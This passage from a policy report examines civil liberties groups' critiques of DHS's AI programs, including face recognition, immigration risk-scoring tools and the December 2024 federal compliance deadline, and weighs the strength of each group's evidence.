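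In July 2026 CRCL issued a notice, listed in AILA's *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026), that withdrew guidance for recipients of federal funds on discrimination against people with limited English. The notice shows that the office still exists and can issue formal decisions, but not that it has enough staff to examine dozens of law enforcement systems or that it ever finished the AI risk framework the auditors asked for.

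The advisory council also still exists, with different members and a different purpose. The current secretary, Markwayne Mullin, added three people in September 2026, including a training commander from the sheriff's office in Tampa, Florida, and recommended them for their experience in law enforcement and the private sector. *DHS Secretary Mullin Appoints Three New Members to Homeland Security Advisory Council* calls the body the "America First HSAC" and refers to its "refreshed focus".

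## How civil liberties groups responded

No civil liberties group appears to have published a response to the Mission Focused report, though someone may have filed a letter with the council that drew no notice. The Brennan Center for Justice, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), UnidosUS, and the immigrant rights groups Mijente and Just Futures Law published several of the most detailed critiques of DHS's AI over the following year, but these do not mention the report. The groups were responding to DHS's own policies, its AI inventory and the White House's rules for federal agencies, so their arguments apply to the report only indirectly.

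The lack of interest isn't very surprising. The report wasn't binding, and within seven weeks of the council's vote President Biden signed an executive order on AI that led to rules DHS had to follow.

CDT and UnidosUS mostly asked for stricter rules on how DHS uses AI. EPIC wanted law enforcement to stop using face recognition. The Brennan Center's writers wanted safeguards for most systems and no AI in a few programs.

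### Adding AI to programs that may not work

In *As DHS Implements New AI Technologies, It Must Overcome Old Shortcomings* (Just Security, May 2024), Faiza Patel and Spencer Reynolds of the Brennan Center argued that DHS should not add AI to a program until it knows the program works. Their main examples were social media monitoring and terrorism screening, which they said DHS appears never to have tested. They also cited a study that found the government's terrorism watchlist consisted almost entirely of Muslim names. A model built on that list could repeat its bias across many more people.

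The evidence on social media is the most persuasive part of the civil liberties groups' case because much of it comes from the government. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to a group of senators, Patel (2023) counted at least 12 DHS monitoring programs. A 2016 DHS brief on refugee vetting found no clear links between applicants' social media and national security concerns, even for applicants whom other checks had flagged. The next year, the Inspector General found that DHS had not measured whether these programs worked. Officials who later used social media to vet visa applicants concluded that it added "no value".

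These results are a good reason to require DHS to show an improvement in a trial before it expands the monitoring. They do not prove that AI would fail at the same job, since a newer model might read a foreign language or a sarcastic post much better than the tools and staff of 2016 did.

DHS based its case for AI on other parts of its work. Reason's *Be Wary of the Department of Homeland Security's AI Ambitions* (2024) quotes the department's list of promising areas, which includes "countering fentanyl trafficking" and fighting online child sexual abuse. Robert Silvers, the under secretary for policy, said DHS should be "early and aggressive adopters" of AI while leading on rules for its own programs, according to GovCIO Media's *DHS Wants to Be an AI Early Adopter* (2023). The best figure DHS offered was the 240 seizures Hysen cited from models that flag vehicles at the border.

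That is a real benefit, but it doesn't answer the Brennan Center's argument, because success at finding drugs is little evidence that AI would improve vetting. Officers who search a car learn within hours whether the model was right, but DHS may never learn whether someone it refused a visa because of an old post was dangerous.

### Safeguards, and who would enforce them

In Just Security, Patel and Reynolds also wanted Mayorkas to split the jobs of Chief AI Officer and chief information officer, both of which Hysen held, because the pressure to deliver technology could overwhelm the duty to protect people from it. The Justice Department and the Department of Health and Human Services had already separated the two. Patel and Reynolds wrote that the Chief AI Officer should never waive the White House safeguards for a new system, and should waive them for an existing one only for a limited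 time and with a plan to fix it. DHS's proposed 2025 budget sought $5 million to staff the Chief AI Officer's office, which they thought was far too little.

The White House rules largely exempted intelligence agencies and national security systems. Patel and Reynolds asked Mayorkas to apply the safeguards anyway to DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, which had targeted protesters and journalists in 2020.

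CDT made the fullest case for regulated use at a House hearing on 22 May 2024. Its witness, Jake Laperruque, was the only one from an advocacy group; according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Advancing Innovation (AI)* (2025), the other three came from technology companies. Laperruque (2024), in *Testimony of Jake Laperruque*, credited DHS's AI Roadmap with promising rigorous testing and protection of civil rights. He then proposed seven principles for government AI:

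- train it on suitable data
- have independent experts test it against high standards
- use it only for the task it was designed for
- let only trained staff use it, and have people corroborate its results
- assign clear responsibility for it inside the agency
- protect constitutional and human rights
- build in transparency and oversight

Laperruque wanted AI systems to be tested in real conditions, with the same settings officers would use, before an agency buys them and regularly afterwards. He also wanted a person to approve any AI action that may affect someone's rights, such as choosing a target for surveillance. The council's amendment on human involvement, as the trade press reported it, did not go that far.

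The council could have recommended nearly all of this in its advisory report, including independent tests, training and separate jobs for the two officers. The central AI office it proposed could have carried out much of it.

Enforcement from outside DHS is harder because it needs Congress, and the council could only have recommended it. Laperruque thought agencies often police themselves badly and wanted independent checks so that an agency could not roll back its own limits. He proposed an AI oversight board with security clearances, modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Patel had suggested a similar body five months earlier. In 2014 the privacy board found that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records had no meaningful counterterrorism value, and Congress outlawed the program the following year.

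Events soon supported Laperruque's worry. About nine months after he testified, the text of DHS's face recognition directive disappeared from its website.

The leaders of the House committee accepted the general concern. Its Republican chairman, Mark Green, praised several DHS uses of AI but said airport face recognition raised substantial privacy concerns. Bennie Thompson, who later criticized Mobile Fortify, said he was confident that DHS would protect civil rights.

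DHS responded that it already had good rules. When DHS (2023) announced its AI policies, Hysen said they would ensure that its use of AI was "free from discrimination". He promised too much, since requiring tests for discrimination does not guarantee their results. In December 2024, DHS said it was exceeding government-wide standards on transparency, accountability and responsible use. That is hard to reconcile with the critical audit its Inspector General issued six weeks later.

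### Face recognition

UnidosUS criticized Directive 026-11 directly. Peter Mina, a deputy officer at CRCL, had defended it before the US Commission on Civil Rights in March 2024, pointing to its requirements for testing and for review of new uses before they begin. In *Supplemental Written Testimony on Civil Rights Implications of Federal Use*, MacCleery and Ruiz (2024) replied for UnidosUS that these commitments were too vague to enforce. They said DHS had not promised to publish its test results, had no detailed public plan for acting on them, and gave the people it scans no part in designing or judging the systems.

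Mina had offered to provide information about the directive at public events. MacCleery and Ruiz answered that informing people is different from consulting them. They wanted each agency to have a community advisory committee and a channel for complaints. They also suggested finding out whether airline passengers understand that they can refuse a face scan.

DHS partly addressed one of these criticisms in January 2025, when it published results for eight priority uses. UnidosUS overstated its case when it wrote that the technical standards "do not yet really exist", because the directive cited international standards and federal guidance, as the testimony's own footnote shows. Its better point was that DHS could misuse face recognition even if the technology were perfectly accurate.

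EPIC based its argument for ending police use of facial recognition on that idea in comments to DHS and the Justice Department in January 2024. Part of the argument concerned errors. Someone has to choose a photo and a database before an algorithm runs, and may edit the photo. In 2019, Las Vegas police used unsuitable photos in nearly half of their searches, and New York police once searched with a picture of a celebrity who resembled the suspect. In federal tests, algorithms that did very well on mugshots had error rates above 20 percent on side views and poor webcam images.

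EPIC cited a warning in a 2020 study, sponsored by DHS's own science directorate, that people checking an algorithm's matches may lean towards accepting wrong ones. This is a problem for human review, the usual safeguard against such errors, and for the council's amendment.

EPIC said it would object to face recognition even if the technology made no errors, because police could then identify everyone at a protest, and people who expect that may stay home. It cited a GAO finding that at least six agencies had used face recognition on Black Lives Matter protesters.

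Testing cannot resolve EPIC's objection to police face recognition. The council could have recommended that DHS give it up, but Mayorkas had asked how DHS could best use AI, so that recommendation would have gone against the council's assignment. A report that kept to the assignment could have met most of CDT's requests without meeting EPIC's main one.

EPIC also proposed rules in case the government kept using the technology. Officers would need a warrant based on probable cause and could search only for suspects in serious violent felonies. They would need independent evidence before an arrest, and a witness picking the matched person out of a photo lineup would not count. Independent auditors would check each system at least once a year. Laperruque likewise called for warrants, a limit to serious crimes, and disclosure to people who are arrested. The two groups disagreed about whether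 police should use face recognition at all, but they wanted quite similar rules for as long as police did.

EPIC's position is hardest to defend in child abuse cases. DHS had used Clearview AI for searches in old child exploitation cases, and EPIC objected to a Politico newsletter's claim that DHS had used it to "crack" hundreds of them. The underlying Forbes story reported hundreds of identifications of children and abusers but mentioned only one arrest linked to face recognition. EPIC was right to ask for accurate claims, but identifying an abused child is valuable even before an arrest. Both EPIC's ban and its fallback rules, which prohibit searching databases like Clearview's, would give up this benefit. Preventing mass surveillance may justify this loss, but the loss is large.

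### Immigration decisions and the December 2024 deadline

Mijente and Just Futures Law focused on software that affects whether people can stay in the country. Besides the asylum and detention tools described earlier, their June 2024 study, by Mao and colleagues, identified Predicted to Naturalize, which recommends decisions on citizenship applications, and a tool in development to predict whether officers should approve visa extensions. The groups worried that these models would learn from biased decisions. Research on citizenship applications from 2014 to 2018 had found that officers were less likely to approve Black, Latino and Muslim applicants, even after controlling for other factors.

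The study's evidence varies in strength. It argued that fraud-detection software would treat asylum seekers unfairly, citing research showing that programs for spotting AI-written text wrongly flag people who are not native English speakers. DHS's asylum tool instead looked for passages that recur across applications, so the research is weak support for the argument at best.

The history of ICE's Risk Classification Assessment, which recommends whether to detain someone, is much stronger evidence. The tool could originally recommend release, but according to Mao and colleagues, ICE changed it in 2015 and 2017 so that it no longer recommended release for anyone. The agency chose to do this, and more accurate software would not have prevented it. The study also found that the "Hurricane Score", which predicts whether a migrant under electronic monitoring will abscond, puts people in its highest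 risk level once the estimated chance passes 42 percent. Some people labeled "very likely" to abscond are therefore, by the tool's own estimate, more likely to comply than to abscond.

The White House rule set a deadline of 1 December 2024 for AI tools that lacked the minimum safeguards, though agencies could seek an extension or waiver. In September 2024, 142 organizations wrote to Mayorkas about the deadline, MeriTalk reported. In the text published by Access Now, a digital rights group that signed the letter, they asked DHS to "cancel or suspend the use of any non-compliant AI tool". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, another digital rights group, described the same letter as a demand that DHS stop using AI in the immigration system.

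Those demands are quite different. Under the letter's wording, DHS could keep a tool if the department tested it, consulted affected people and met the other requirements. Mao and colleagues had made a similarly conditional demand, but they also argued that even an accurate tool would serve a violent system of detention and deportation, an objection that complying with the rule would not have settled.

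Immigrant organizations sued DHS on 3 October for information about how it would prevent discrimination, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Immigrant Groups Sue DHS for Artificial Intelligence Disclosures* (2024). In November, EPIC (2024) and more than 100 other groups asked the White House budget office to make DHS stop using non-compliant systems and to deny it more time to comply. On 19 December, a letter from the Office of Rep. Grijalva (2024) to DHS and the budget office raised the same concern about compliance.

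The campaign got some results. In *Five Findings from an Analysis*, Shah (2025) wrote that DHS met with her organization, Just Futures Law, and answered its questions. By the end of 2024, DHS had shut down the asylum fraud tool and the visa extension tool. Shah credited pressure from civil rights groups, although the deadline may have mattered just as much. She also found that DHS listed some uses as "retired" only because it decided they were not AI.

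DHS kept the Hurricane Score and the detention tool, and said it would not give migrants or their lawyers the software's results for them. It often certified its own compliance instead of using an outside reviewer, and it sought extensions for several surveillance tools, including Babel, which monitors social media.

By the time Shah published her findings in April 2025, President Trump had revoked the executive order behind the deadline, so the groups could no longer rely on the order as they had a few months earlier. Shah wrote that DHS had "gutted" its civil rights office. She urged the groups to find out which personal data DHS's AI systems were using, so that communities could look for new ways to challenge those systems.
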